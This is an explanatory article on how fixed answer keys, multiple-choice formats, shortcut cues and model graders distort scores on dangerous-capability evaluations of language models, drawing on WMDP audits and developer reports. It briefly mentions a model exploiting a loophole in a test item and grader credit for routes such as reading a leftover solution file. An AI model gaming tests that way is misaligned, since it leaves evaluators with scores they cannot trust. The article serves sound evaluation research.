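# How fixed answer keys and constrained formats distort measured dangerous capability

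## What does an automatically marked test of dangerous capability consist of?

A dangerous-capability test is a set of tasks for finding out whether an AI system could help cause severe harm, for example through a biological or chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, run these tests before releasing a new model. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own.

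The results influence whether a developer releases a model, and in what form. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a typical case. Meta tested a code-writing model on hacking exercises and on biology and chemistry questions, and found that it performed about as well as, or worse than, comparable models that anyone could already download. Based on this finding, the company released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

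Machines do much of the marking, mainly because expert marking is slow and expensive. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, says that organisations short of time, expertise or resources commonly use automated tests, but that these tests cannot serve every purpose. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI bodies, warns that the decision to automate pulls evaluators toward whatever a machine can score, and that a convenient proxy can replace the ability they set out to measure.

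### What a low score and a high score are supposed to show

The inability argument is that a system is safe to release because tests show it cannot do the dangerous thing. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out a version in which the system must be too weak to cause unacceptable harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. The argument therefore does not depend on the model refusing bad requests or on anyone watching its users.

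*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps for testing hacking ability. Developers begin with a risk model, which describes who might do harm, by what means and to whom, such as a person without technical training who uses the system to find flaws in the software behind national infrastructure. Nobody can test that directly, so the developers choose proxy tasks, which are exercises whose results should track the real ability. They then set a threshold, ideally by measuring how well more skilled people do on the same exercises without the system. If the untrained person scores below the threshold when using the system, the developers conclude that the system does not raise that person to the higher level of skill.

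The test depends on the inference that if a system fails the exercise, it cannot do the real task. That inference is unsound if the exercise demands something a real attacker would not need, or if the testers did not get the system's best work out of it, which Goemans and colleagues call underelicitation.

Arguing from a high score that a system is dangerous requires a different inference, because passing the exercise would have to be enough, or nearly enough, for doing the real thing. Ho and Berg regard a poor result on biology question sets as a good sign and a strong one as highly ambiguous, since the questions leave out so much of what real work involves. Developers do release models with high scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Reflection AI's Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens. That was the best of thirteen models and nearly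 twice 31%, a score that already exceeds the median expert's. Reflection AI still rated the biological risk "Limited", partly because other downloadable models do about as well. Both Reflection AI and Meta rest their case on the relative claim that the new model adds little to what is already available, rather than on inability in the strict sense.

### Items, keys, graders and budgets

Each question or task in a test is called an item. The answer key is the answer or check that the designers fix in advance, and the grader is the program, model or person that applies it. The attempt budget limits the tokens (chunks of text a model reads and writes), turns, time or submissions the model may use.

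Reflection AI's hacking suite shows all four. Each item is an isolated computer system with a weakness and a secret string hidden inside. The string is the key, and a program compares it with whatever the model submits. The model may issue up to 1,000 commands per attempt.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an item a "task" and each attempt a "trial". It also includes the harness, the software that lets a model run commands, see the output and continue. A score reflects both the model and its harness. Reflection AI acknowledges that a stronger harness could materially raise Beam's hacking score.

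### The common formats

In single-answer multiple choice, the model picks one option from a list, and the wrong options are called distractors. WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 chemistry questions, offers four options for each. Reflection AI uses a program that compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D and takes the highest, so the model doesn't have to write a reply.

In a multiple-response item, the model must select every true statement in a list. The item scores 1 if the set the model selects, *Ŝ*, equals the set of true statements, *S*, and 0 otherwise. The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory troubleshooting, uses this format with four to ten statements per question.

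In other formats, the model writes its own answer. Short answers can be marked by answer matching, in which a second model judges whether the response means the same as a reference answer. Longer responses need a rubric, a list of points that the response must or must not contain. In one biology test in the Beam evaluation, three models grade each response against an expert's rubric and decide by majority vote.

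When the model has to do something on a computer, automatic marking usually checks the result. Capture-the-flag exercises are hacking puzzles that the model passes only by retrieving a planted string, the flag. Unit tests are small programs that check whether software behaves as it should, and a typical coding benchmark passes a repair only if it fixes the fault and breaks nothing else.

Milestones give credit for completing individual steps of a task. Meta had four models try to break into ten practice machines. Whenever a model failed a step, the testers supplied that step's result and let it continue. No model broke into any machine, so all four would have scored zero if only capturing the flag counted, but on average they completed between 41% and 54% of the steps.

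### Correct answers and credited answers

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) treat marking as deciding whether a model's response belongs to the set of all correct answers to a question. For most questions in ordinary language, nobody can list this whole set, because several different answers may be right and each can be phrased in countless ways.

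A test therefore works with a substitute, the set *K* of responses that earn credit under the key. *K* is usually much smaller than *A*. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, make the substitution explicit in a sample instruction for a model grader. The marking guidance is exhaustive, they tell it, and it must not draw on anything else when it marks an answer correct. (Synonyms and equivalent descriptions still count.)

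The grader can make two kinds of error. A false rejection is a correct response that the grader marks wrong (in *A* but outside *K*). A false acceptance is a response that the grader marks right even though it is incorrect (in *K* but outside *A*) or the model got it by a route the task was supposed to exclude, such as reading a solution file that the testers forgot to delete.

False rejections can have mundane causes. The software behind three of Reflection AI's biology tests asked for answers in a template that contained a dollar sign as a placeholder. Some models copied the sign into their replies, and the program then treated a clear selection as missing. Reflection AI noticed and stripped the sign before marking. Otherwise, only those models' scores would have dropped, which could have changed the ranking. In a case from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking item because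 it found a loophole in the airline's policy and produced a better result for the customer than the designers had foreseen.

When a model does the grading, the boundary of *K* is itself blurry. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink had models write laboratory plans, including one for making a petunia resistant to a pesticide, and used another model to mark them against an expert's rubric. A valid method that the rubric's writer had not thought of got a low score. The grader also occasionally gave credit for information that was not in the plan. The researchers ran the grader ten times on each plan and took the median, which makes the score more consistent but does not correct it when a valid method is missing from the rubric.

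Multiple choice avoids most of this by shrinking *A* to the one correct option, so *A* and *K* coincide as long as the key is right. But Chandak and colleagues stress that it also changes the task from producing a right answer to separating one from wrong answers, which leaves room for guessing and shortcuts.

### One question in three formats

Suppose a student extracts DNA from spinach leaves and tries to copy one gene with PCR, a routine method for copying DNA. The student's tube yields nothing. A control tube with purified spinach DNA works well with the same enzyme, temperatures and primers (short strands that mark where copying starts). What could have gone wrong?

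The control rules out the enzyme, the temperatures and the primers, so the problem is in the extract. Compounds from the leaf may have remained after the extraction and be blocking the enzyme, the student may have recovered too little DNA, or the DNA may have broken into pieces too short to copy. A model might have learned about blocking compounds and low yield, but not about broken DNA.

| Format | What the model returns | Mark |
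|---|---|---|
| Four options: blocking compounds and three distractors | Blocking compounds | 1 out of 1 |
| Select all that apply: the three causes and three distractors | Blocking compounds and low yield | 0 out of 1 |
| Free response, with one rubric point for each cause | Blocking compounds and low yield | 2 out of 3 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but its mark is 100%, 0% or 67%, even though no grader made a mistake. In the select-all version, the model scored 0% despite classifying five of the six statements correctly.

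Real results show a similar spread. Four models that Meta ran on a private biology suite scored between about 70% and 77% on the single-answer items and between 29% and 42% on the multiple-response items. The two parts contain different numbers of questions, so the scores can't be compared item by item, and harder content may explain some of the gap.

Marking errors add to the effects of the format. Suppose the model answers the free-response version by suggesting that alcohol from the washing step stayed in the extract. This happens in real laboratories and does stop the reaction, but the rubric has no point for it. This is a false rejection. Suppose instead that the model names the blocking compounds but then advises the student to add more of the extract. It earns the point, even though following the advice would add more of the compounds blocking the enzyme.

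### The yardstick

Which of the three marks is most accurate depends on what the mark is for. For judging danger, a score should reflect what the system could do for a real user with realistic time, tools and chances to try again. The further a score is from this, in either direction, the more it distorts. By that standard, the zero in the table looks plainly too low, since a student with two plausible causes could check both and come back with another question. The full mark is too generous, because it leaves out a gap that would matter if the DNA had broken up.

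NAAIMES similarly recommends that test conditions reflect the conditions of use as far as practical. Meta's hacking tests partly do this. Meta counted an exercise as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, reasoning that real attackers can try more than once. It limited each attempt to fifteen minutes, noting that successful runs nearly always finished well before then. But the models had only two basic tools, and Meta acknowledges that richer ones might have brought out more ability.

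Nobody can measure dangerous capability directly. The closest approximation is a human uplift study, in which people attempt a task with and without the AI system. Pencharz and colleagues call these studies the gold standard, but also slow and expensive. The results can also be hard to interpret. Reflection AI gave twenty people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory procedure, ten with Beam and ten with a rival model, Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero, and one participant accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total. No participant entered a laboratory, so the study could not measure how well either model helps users troubleshoot failed experiments, which Pencharz and colleagues expect to be a major bottleneck.

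## How much of a multiple-choice score can be earned without knowing the answer?

Multiple choice avoids most marking errors, but it also gives marks to models that do not know the answer. A model can guess at random, or rule out the options that look wrong and choose among the rest. On some items, the options reveal enough for a model to infer the question and answer it without seeing it. This last method takes some knowledge of the subject, so it would be odd to call it cheating.

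Anyone can calculate the score expected from random guessing. To measure the other two, testers hide the question and show the model only the options. The share of items it gets right is its choice-only accuracy.

### Correcting for blind guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *p* of the items and guesses at random on the rest, with *m* options per item. It gets every item it knows and one in *m* of the others, so its expected score *x* is

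*x* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*m*

Rearranging gives the standard correction for guessing:

*p* = (*x* − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*)

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small downloadable model from Meta, scored 72.43% on a public biology test with four options per item. The formula gives (0.7243 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.632. By this estimate, the model could answer 63.2% of the questions without guessing, and lucky guesses added about nine points to its score.

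The correction never changes the order of models on the same test, but it widens the gaps between their scores, by a third when there are four options. It also assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model with a false belief will pick a distractor more often than it would by guessing, so the formula understates what it knows. When a model has partial knowledge, the formula overstates how many answers it knows. If Llama could reject one distractor on every item it did not know, it would be guessing among three options, and the same 72.43% would mean it knew 58.6% of the answers. If it could reject two, the figure would be 44.9%.

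Even guessing without reading the questions can score above 1/*m* if some letters are correct more often than others. *RippleBench* (2025) is a set of four-option questions that software generated from the topics of an existing biology test. The correct answer is C in 44.1% of them and B in another 37.6%, so always answering C scores 44.1% instead of the 25% expected from random guessing. The stated *m* can also be wrong. *Video-Index* (2026), an audit of video-understanding tests, lists some whose items don't have the declared number of options.

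### Weak distractors and guessable questions

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an item that a model can answer in two ways without seeing the question. The options include a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink. It might also notice that the others do not degrade, suspect that the question is about recycling, and choose the can. The first method does not depend on what the question is about, while the second comes close to answering the item as its writer intended.

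In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the answer options from 1,000 items in each of three general tests, to find out which methods the models use. Every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. They then sorted 180 pieces of reasoning that three of the models wrote while answering ARC items. In some, the models relied on trivial cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. More often, they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the question.

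When a model guessed a question and then chose the right option, the guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, a test of 57 mostly academic subjects. When it chose a wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%. A model's written reasoning is not always the real cause of its answer, so the researchers treat it only as soft evidence. The reasoning did pass some checks, though. For example, GPT-5 correctly identified a model's chosen option from its reasoning more than 90% of the time.

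Choice-only accuracy therefore mixes marks that took no relevant knowledge with marks that took a good deal of it.

### WMDP with the questions hidden

The biology test on which Llama scored 72.43% is part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published WMDP in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a set of 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions are proxies that cover knowledge leading up to, close to or forming part of dangerous knowledge. The writers removed anything that experts flagged as sensitive, including 122 biology questions.

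Like Ho and Berg, Li and colleagues treat a low score as reassuring and a high one as inconclusive. Developers still use the test. Meta's 2026 report on its code-writing model gives scores for four models on all 1,273 biology items (WMDP-Bio), ranging from 78.1% to 86.4%. Correcting for guessing lowers that range to between 70.8% and 81.9%.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on text filtered to remove material about dual-use biology (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses), so they needed a test that would show whether the models lacked that knowledge. They found that choosing the longest option every time earns 46% on WMDP-Bio. Random guessing on its 1,273 items would score within about 2.4 points of 25% nineteen times in twenty, so 46% is far beyond what luck would produce. Even after the correction for guessing, this score would imply knowledge of 28% of the answers,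 although choosing the longest option requires no biology.

When the questions were hidden, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Memorisation of WMDP, a public test, is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the best of the three, Llama 3.3, has a reported training cutoff of December 2023, three months before the test came out.

All three models answered the same 405 items correctly, 31.81% of the total. O'Brien and colleagues call these shortcut items. The remaining 868 make up a subset named WMDP-Bio Robust. They then gave seven smaller models the complete items, with the questions visible:

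| Model | All 1,273 items | 405 shortcut items | 868 robust items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 89.14% | 64.63% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.60% | 87.16% | 61.41% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.32% | 86.67% | 58.29% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66.38% | 87.65% | 56.45% |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.86% | 85.68% | 53.69% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04% | 79.51% | 52.42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' own model, unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |

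Removing the shortcut items lowers every model's score by about 8 to 10 points but does not change the ranking of the seven models.

### Shortcut items or easy items?

Three models that each get about half the items right will all be right on some of the same items by chance. If their successes were independent, this would happen on 0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012 = 14.1% of the items, or about 179. The actual number is more than twice that, so something in those options steers all three models toward the correct one. On the 868 robust items, the same figures imply choice-only scores of about 34%, 29% and 27%, not far above chance. Part of that drop is automatic, because at least one of the three models got each of these items wrong.

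The overlap does not show what the models are responding to. It could be the length or phrasing of the options, or the correct option could state a well-known fact while the distractors state things that any model with some knowledge of biology would recognise as false. Such an item is easy with or without the question. Removing it lowers every model's score, but some of the lost marks were earned through knowledge of biology.

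Models that O'Brien and colleagues trained for another purpose offer a way to separate the two explanations. They have the same architecture and differ mainly in how strictly the researchers filtered dual-use biology out of the training text.

| Training text | Shortcut items | Robust items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.33% | 43.20% | 30 points |
| Weak filter | 56.79% | 33.87% | 23 points |
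| Strong filter | 49.14% | 34.68% | 14 points |

Filtering out the biology lowered scores by 17 to 24 points on the shortcut items, which the audit throws out, and by about 9 points on the robust ones. Surface cues alone therefore did not decide the shortcut items, because the filtering would then have hardly changed those scores.

The filtered models still do much better on the shortcut items than on the robust ones. About half of the original 30-point gap remains after the strong filter, and about three quarters remains after the weak one. Because the filters were imperfect, this remainder is only a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from the options themselves or from general biology that the filters left in.

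The filtered models' results also show that 25% is the wrong floor for this test. These models scored around 40% on the full set, although they had read little of the relevant material, so a score near 25% may reflect more than ignorance. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues used an "unlearning" method, which tries to erase selected knowledge from a trained model, and lowered the biology score of the model Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3%. A model that had only lost the facts should probably have scored higher than that. The method may also have damaged the model's ability to deal with questions on the subject.

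### Training a model on the options alone

The three models in the WMDP-Bio audit had not been trained to answer without the question, so they could use only the cues they happened to pick up. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the correct option from the options alone, and tested it on items held out from training. This test measures how much the correct options differ from the wrong ones in ways a model can learn.

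| Test | Blind guessing | Trained on options alone | After correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |

Before this training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro. An audit that prompts a model with only the answer choices, without training it first, can therefore miss a large share of the cues.

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra distractors, raising the number of options from four to ten. Blind guessing therefore scores 10% on average instead of 25%. Yet the trained model did slightly better on it than on MMLU, and after the correction its advantage over chance nearly doubled. This is probably because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the added distractors but not the correct answers. If its phrasing differs consistently from that of the original exam writers, a model can use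 the difference to identify wrong options. A model that recognised all six added distractors in an item would only have to choose among four options, without knowing anything about the subject. Chandak and colleagues found the same pattern in an imitation of MMLU whose questions and options all came from a language model, where the trained model reached 61%.

Extra distractors can also be implausible or accidentally correct. In the *BenchMarker* audit, the share of items with implausible distractors rises from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with a distractor that is actually correct rises from 10% to 22%. In one physics item, the key is "zero" and one of the distractors is "does not change". A correct distractor can lower a score instead of inflating it, because a model that knows the answer can still lose the mark.

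### Do models use the shortcuts when they can see the question?

A model that can answer without the question may still use it when a real test shows it. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that share the same two options but have different answers. For example, both questions might offer "the sun" and "the rain", with "the sun" correct for one and "the rain" for the other. A model that looks only at the options can score at most 50% on these pairs.

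They assembled 820 such questions from six sets of commonsense questions and gave them to twelve models. A model that owed its rank on the original questions to shortcuts should have dropped on the new ones, but none dropped much. The two rankings agreed with a Kendall's tau of about 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. Chandak and colleagues accept the point, and say their own results do not show that models take shortcuts whenever they can.

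This is good evidence that shortcuts do not decide which model ranks highest, but much weaker evidence that the scores themselves are accurate. If all twelve models gained ten points from the answer options, the ranking would not change. A developer who compares a score with a fixed danger threshold needs the score to be accurate, and a correct ranking does not ensure that. The models were also from the Llama 2 generation, and the questions did not cover specialist science.

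Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues offer mixed hints about whether models can gain points without knowing the answers. Giving two of their models extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised their scores on the robust items by only about two points, which suggests that practice with the format helps little. In another experiment, they trained filtered models on biology papers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to be false. The models' scores often went up, even though false papers should not teach true biology. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the papers made the models familiar enough with the language of the field to exploit the answer options.

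Balepur and Rudinger warn against subtracting choice-only accuracy from the full score, because a model may be able to answer an item from knowledge even if it could also have guessed it. The audit still allows a rough estimate. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 922 of the 1,273 items correctly, 361 of them shortcut items and 561 robust. If it answered every item either from knowledge or by blind guessing, it answered 63.2% of the items from knowledge. If none of its correct answers on shortcut items came from knowledge, and it guessed blindly on the robust items it could not answer from knowledge, the figure falls to about 459 items, or 36%. These estimates leave between 9 and 36 points of the 72-point score in doubt, though the upper figure is surely too high, given how much the biology text helped on the shortcut items.

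### Auditing and rewriting the items

The easiest remedy is to run the choice-only test and publish its result next to the main score, so that readers can see how much of that score a model could earn without knowing the answer. *Video-Index* does this in its audit with Claude Opus 5. It also calculates the score from always choosing the position where the correct answer appears most often, and checks whether a model's accuracy changes when the options are reordered.

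Removing the items that fail is riskier because it can discard real measurements of knowledge, as the filtered models showed, and still leave many cues in place. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up version of a commonsense test called HellaSwag. Models prompted with only the options do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the model that Chandak and colleagues trained on options alone scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. WMDP-Bio Robust may have the same weakness, since O'Brien and colleagues also selected its items by prompting models, without training one on the options.

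BenchMarker introduces a tool of the same name that tries not to flag items that models answer for good reasons. Three strong models see the options without the question, choose an answer and guess what the question was. The tool flags an item as a shortcut only if the models choose correctly and the guessed question does not match the real one. Requiring this mismatch reduces the share of suspect items on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, from 83% to 6%. O'Brien and colleagues did not include such a check, so some of their 405 items might not count as shortcuts under it.

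This stricter standard flags 12% of items in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, even though the trained classifier found much more to exploit in MMLU-Pro. BenchMarker looks for items that current models can answer by what looks like a shortcut, without special training, while the trained classifier shows what a model could learn to exploit. The classifier's result is hard to dismiss for a developer whose models have trained on large numbers of multiple-choice questions.

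BenchMarker also checks each item against 19 rules that teachers use when writing exams, for example that every wrong option must be plausible and that the question's grammar must not give away the answer. Across twelve general tests, models averaged 75% on items that broke two or more rules and 83% on the others. Bad writing therefore seems to lower models' scores more often than it raises them, although harder subjects may also produce more badly written items.

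The tool's best judge of shortcuts agreed with human reviewers only 82% of the time. The twelve tests do not include WMDP, and Balepur and colleagues say they have not examined specialist fields such as medicine. Models also cannot reliably fix the flaws the tool finds. When the researchers asked three models to repair TruthfulQA items, the share with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items contained a new error.

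Writing individual items carefully does make them harder to guess, at least in small cases. A study of reasoning by Balepur and colleagues describes an item that asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the bottle. O'Brien and colleagues took similar care with 1,000 new biology questions. They told the model that wrote the questions which letter should hold the correct answer, and asked it not to make that answer the longest. For WMDP-Bio, they went further and tried leaving the options out of the prompt.

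## What happens to scores when the answer options are removed?

People who ask a chatbot for help rarely supply a list of answers that is sure to include the right one. The format gap is the difference between a model's scores on the same items with and without answer options. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, it ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 points. Lucky guesses explain only part of the gap, and some of it has little to do with the model's ability.

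### Recognising, verifying and producing an answer

In the earlier example, a student's attempt to copy a spinach gene failed. A model recognises the answer if it picks "blocking compounds" from a list of four causes. It verifies the answer if it is given only the claim that blocking compounds spoiled the reaction and correctly judges whether that is true. It produces the answer if it names the compounds itself when the student asks what went wrong.

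Chandak and colleagues compare the difficulty of these tasks by asking whether a perfect solver of one could also solve another. A perfect verifier could always recognise the right answer among several options by checking each one. But a solver that always recognises the right answer may be unable to verify a single claim, because it may rely on elimination, which only works when there are other options to rule out and one is sure to be right.

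A right answer is easier to produce when there are more of them. A perfect verifier with no other way to produce one would have to check candidates until one passes. If it draws candidates at random, this takes 1,000 checks on average when one in 1,000 is correct, but only 20 when 50 in 1,000 are. When many answers are right, producing one can be easier than verifying an arbitrary claim. This matters for dangerous capability because someone with a harmful aim needs only one method that works, and there may be several.

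On common tests, actual models are much better at recognizing a correct answer than at verifying or producing one. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen models of different sizes the same questions in all three forms, drawn from MMLU-Pro and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) seemed to have almost mastered the multiple-choice versions. When the models had to produce the answer, even the largest, with 32 billion parameters, was right only about 60% of the time. Scores for verifying were close to those for producing.

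### Comparing marking methods on mathematics

MATH is useful for comparing marking methods because a program can check whether a free response equals the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest MATH problems and treated the program's marks as the truth. They then measured how well other methods agreed with those marks, problem by problem, using Scott's pi:

π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

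Here *P*ₒ is the share of problems on which two methods give the same mark, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Marking method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Cloze: compare the likelihoods of preset answers | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice with all options shown | 0.26 |
| Separate verification of each option | 0.43 |
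| DeepSeek v3 judges the free response without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matches the free response to the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 matches the free response to the reference answer | 0.98 |

When the multiple-choice result differed from the program's, 85% of the errors were false acceptances, in which the model picked the right option on a problem it could not solve without the answer options.

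Separate verification gives credit only if the model accepts the correct option and rejects all the others. Its total score was nearly right, at about 50% compared with 52% from answer matching. When both scores are near half, a pi of 0.43 means that the methods disagree on about 28% of the problems, compared with about 1.5% for a pi of 0.97. Separate verification's errors in each direction happened to cancel out, so a developer who looked only at the total would not notice them and could be badly wrong about which problems the model can solve.

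Having the reference answer matters more than the size of the grader. DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as the small Qwen model, but it graded much worse without the reference answer than the Qwen model did with it. A matcher only has to check whether the response means the same thing as the reference answer, while a judge without a reference has to work out whether the response is right, which can be almost as hard as solving the problem.

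### Do model graders agree with people?

Most questions in dangerous-capability tests have answers in ordinary language, which a mathematics program cannot check. To test answer matching on such questions, two of the researchers marked free responses to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (198 difficult science questions) by hand.

For MMLU-Pro, they had DeepSeek v3 filter out questions that make no sense without their options, which cut the set from about 12,000 to 5,500. They then drew a subject-balanced sample of 800 and divided it equally among four models. The same four models each answered every GPQA-Diamond question, giving 792 responses. The two researchers compared each response with the reference answer, using web searches and calculators where needed. They also rated whether the question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one correct answer. The comparison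 kept only the questions that met both criteria, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

On these questions, recent DeepSeek and Llama models agreed with a human marker about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Even Qwen3-4B came close. Multiple choice and judges without a reference answer did much worse. More than 80% of the errors made by two strong judges, DeepSeek v3 and o4-mini, were wrong answers marked as correct. In a dangerous-capability test, such a judge would make a model look more capable than it is.

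The human markers judged whether a response matched the reference answer, not whether it was true, so people and matchers can agree closely even when the answer key is wrong. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could fool a matcher by giving a vague answer or listing several answers. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well and being suspicious of a model that does well only under answer matching.

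Longer responses are harder to mark than short answers. In 2025, RAND, a US research organisation, tried automatic marking on laboratory instructions written by eleven models (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*). The researchers reported that their model grader performed as well as human experts in preliminary checks using their own rubrics, but said that firm conclusions would need a more rigorous study of its accuracy. They also said that the order of steps was difficult to capture in a rubric. Answer matching avoids this difficulty only because it deals with short answers to questions with one correct answer.

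### The fall on GPQA-Diamond

Chandak and colleagues then compared 17 models' scores with and without answer options on the questions that had passed the human check. Without the options, scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20%, and the best models scored 60%.

Blind guessing explains only some of this. GPQA has four options per question, so a model that can produce 60% of the answers and guesses on the rest would score 70%. The best models scored above 70% with options, and some of the extra marks probably came from ruling out wrong options or from the cues in the options that raise choice-only accuracy.

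The models' written work suggests another source. They usually tried to solve a multiple-choice question as if it had no options, then looked for their answer in the list. If it was missing, they tried again or examined the options one by one. The list therefore warned them about some of their mistakes, which a free-response question cannot do. (These second attempts also made their responses longer, so testing with multiple choice cost about as much as free response with answer matching, or more.)

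The ranking of the models changed too. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B dropped considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Several commercial chat models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up. Blind guessing would not change the order of the models, so the options must have helped some models more than others in another way. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the commercial models moved up because their developers had optimised them for conversation.

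These changes matter for release decisions that rest on comparisons with other models, as Meta's and Reflection AI's did. A comparison based on multiple-choice scores might not hold when users ask open questions.

The size of the drop in scores may be out of date. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* reports multiple-choice scores on GPQA of 39% for GPT-4 in late 2023 and 92% for GPT-5.2 two years later. Chandak and colleagues tested models from between those dates. A model that scores 92% with options has fewer marks to gain from guessing, but that score alone does not show how many of the answers it could produce without them.

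### Questions that need their options

A large format gap can also come from the questions. Some, such as "Which of the following is correct?", can't be answered without the options. Others still make sense but become too broad. If a question asks for one challenge in growing cells, a model could name dozens, but the key contains only the one that appeared in the list. A grader that follows the key would reject most of the right answers. The lower score would look like a loss of ability, even though the model was only missing a hint about which answer the writer wanted.

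This is why Chandak and colleagues filtered out more than half the questions overall. For MMLU-Pro, the first filter kept about 46%, and 62% of the sampled questions then passed the human check. This suggests that less than 30% of the original test would pass both, although the first filter was deliberately strict and probably removed some usable questions.

A much larger share of the surviving questions also come from science and mathematics, where answers are often unique, and a far smaller share from law, psychology and history. The measured gap therefore applies to questions with short, definite answers. It is much weaker evidence about laboratory troubleshooting, where several explanations may fit the same failure. A tester has to choose between filtering, which makes the questions less representative, and keeping the vague questions, which exaggerates the gap.

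### Cloze scores on WMDP-Bio

Cloze scoring avoids free responses altogether. O'Brien and colleagues used it on WMDP-Bio. They gave a model the question without the list of options and calculated how likely it was to continue with each of the four preset answers. For an answer made up of *n* tokens, the calculation starts from

log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ

where each *p* is the probability of one token, given the question and the tokens before it. Dividing the total by the answer's length keeps long answers from losing merely because they are long. The answer with the highest result counts as the model's choice, although the model has not written anything.

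| Model | Multiple choice, 1,273 items | Cloze, 1,076 items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 46.28% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.60% | 49.81% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.32% | 42.94% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66.38% | 45.35% |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.86% | 38.10% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04% | 36.15% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' own model, unfiltered | 52.79% | 36.34% |

Llama's score drops by 26 points without the options, but the two scores cover different questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed 197 questions that depend on seeing all the options, such as those with "Both A and C" as an answer. With options, Llama answered 922 questions correctly. Even if those included all 197 removed questions, it answered 725 of the remaining 1,076 correctly, or 67.4%. The drop on the shared questions is therefore at least 21 points.

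The models' ranking also changes. Tulu overtakes Llama, and the instruction-trained version of OLMo overtakes the base version. Gemma-3 4B falls behind O'Brien and colleagues' model by only two items, which means very little.

Llama's 46% score does not show how many of these questions it could answer in its own words, because cloze scoring only compares the probabilities of the preset answers. Suppose the question is why bread rises and the correct preset answer is "carbon dioxide released during fermentation by yeast". A model that would have written "the yeast makes gas" may give that exact wording a lower probability than a simple distractor such as "heat from the oven", and so be marked wrong. A model that would have written something false can also be marked right, if the correct preset answer happens to be the most probable of the four.

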